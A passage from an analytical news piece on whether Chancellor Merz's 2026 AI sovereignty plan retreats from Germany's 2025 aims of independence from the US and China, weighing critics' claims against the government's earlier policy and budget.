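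In one respect the message became weaker between the two summits. In 2025 the aim was to become less dependent. In 2026 Merz's minimum was to avoid *entire* dependence, which Germany could do while becoming more dependent than it is today. His ambition, however, covered everything from hardware to software. Almost any policy fits between that minimum and that ambition, including his government's previous one.

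Leisegang sees a retreat because Merz and President Macron campaigned vigorously in 2025 for independence from the United States and China, whereas the government now uses American frontier models as an interim solution. The Zentrum instead sees little change since the promises of 2025. The two critics are linked through Beckedahl, who founded netzpolitik.org, the news site where Leisegang is joint editor-in-chief, and later co-founded the Zentrum.

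The plan largely continues the German government's existing policy. The government did not promise in 2025 to stop using American technology, and its data-centre strategy of March 2026 welcomed investors from outside the EU. It has also followed up on some of the European plans, including the joint AI centre with France. The larger change came in June, when an order from Washington turned a possible loss of access into a real one. Merz's language became more urgent after that, but he kept seeking American investment, most visibly in October.

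Merz's coalition has since passed the 2027 budget, which increases funding for AI computing infrastructure. That increase was already in the summer draft, so it can't be a response to the speech.
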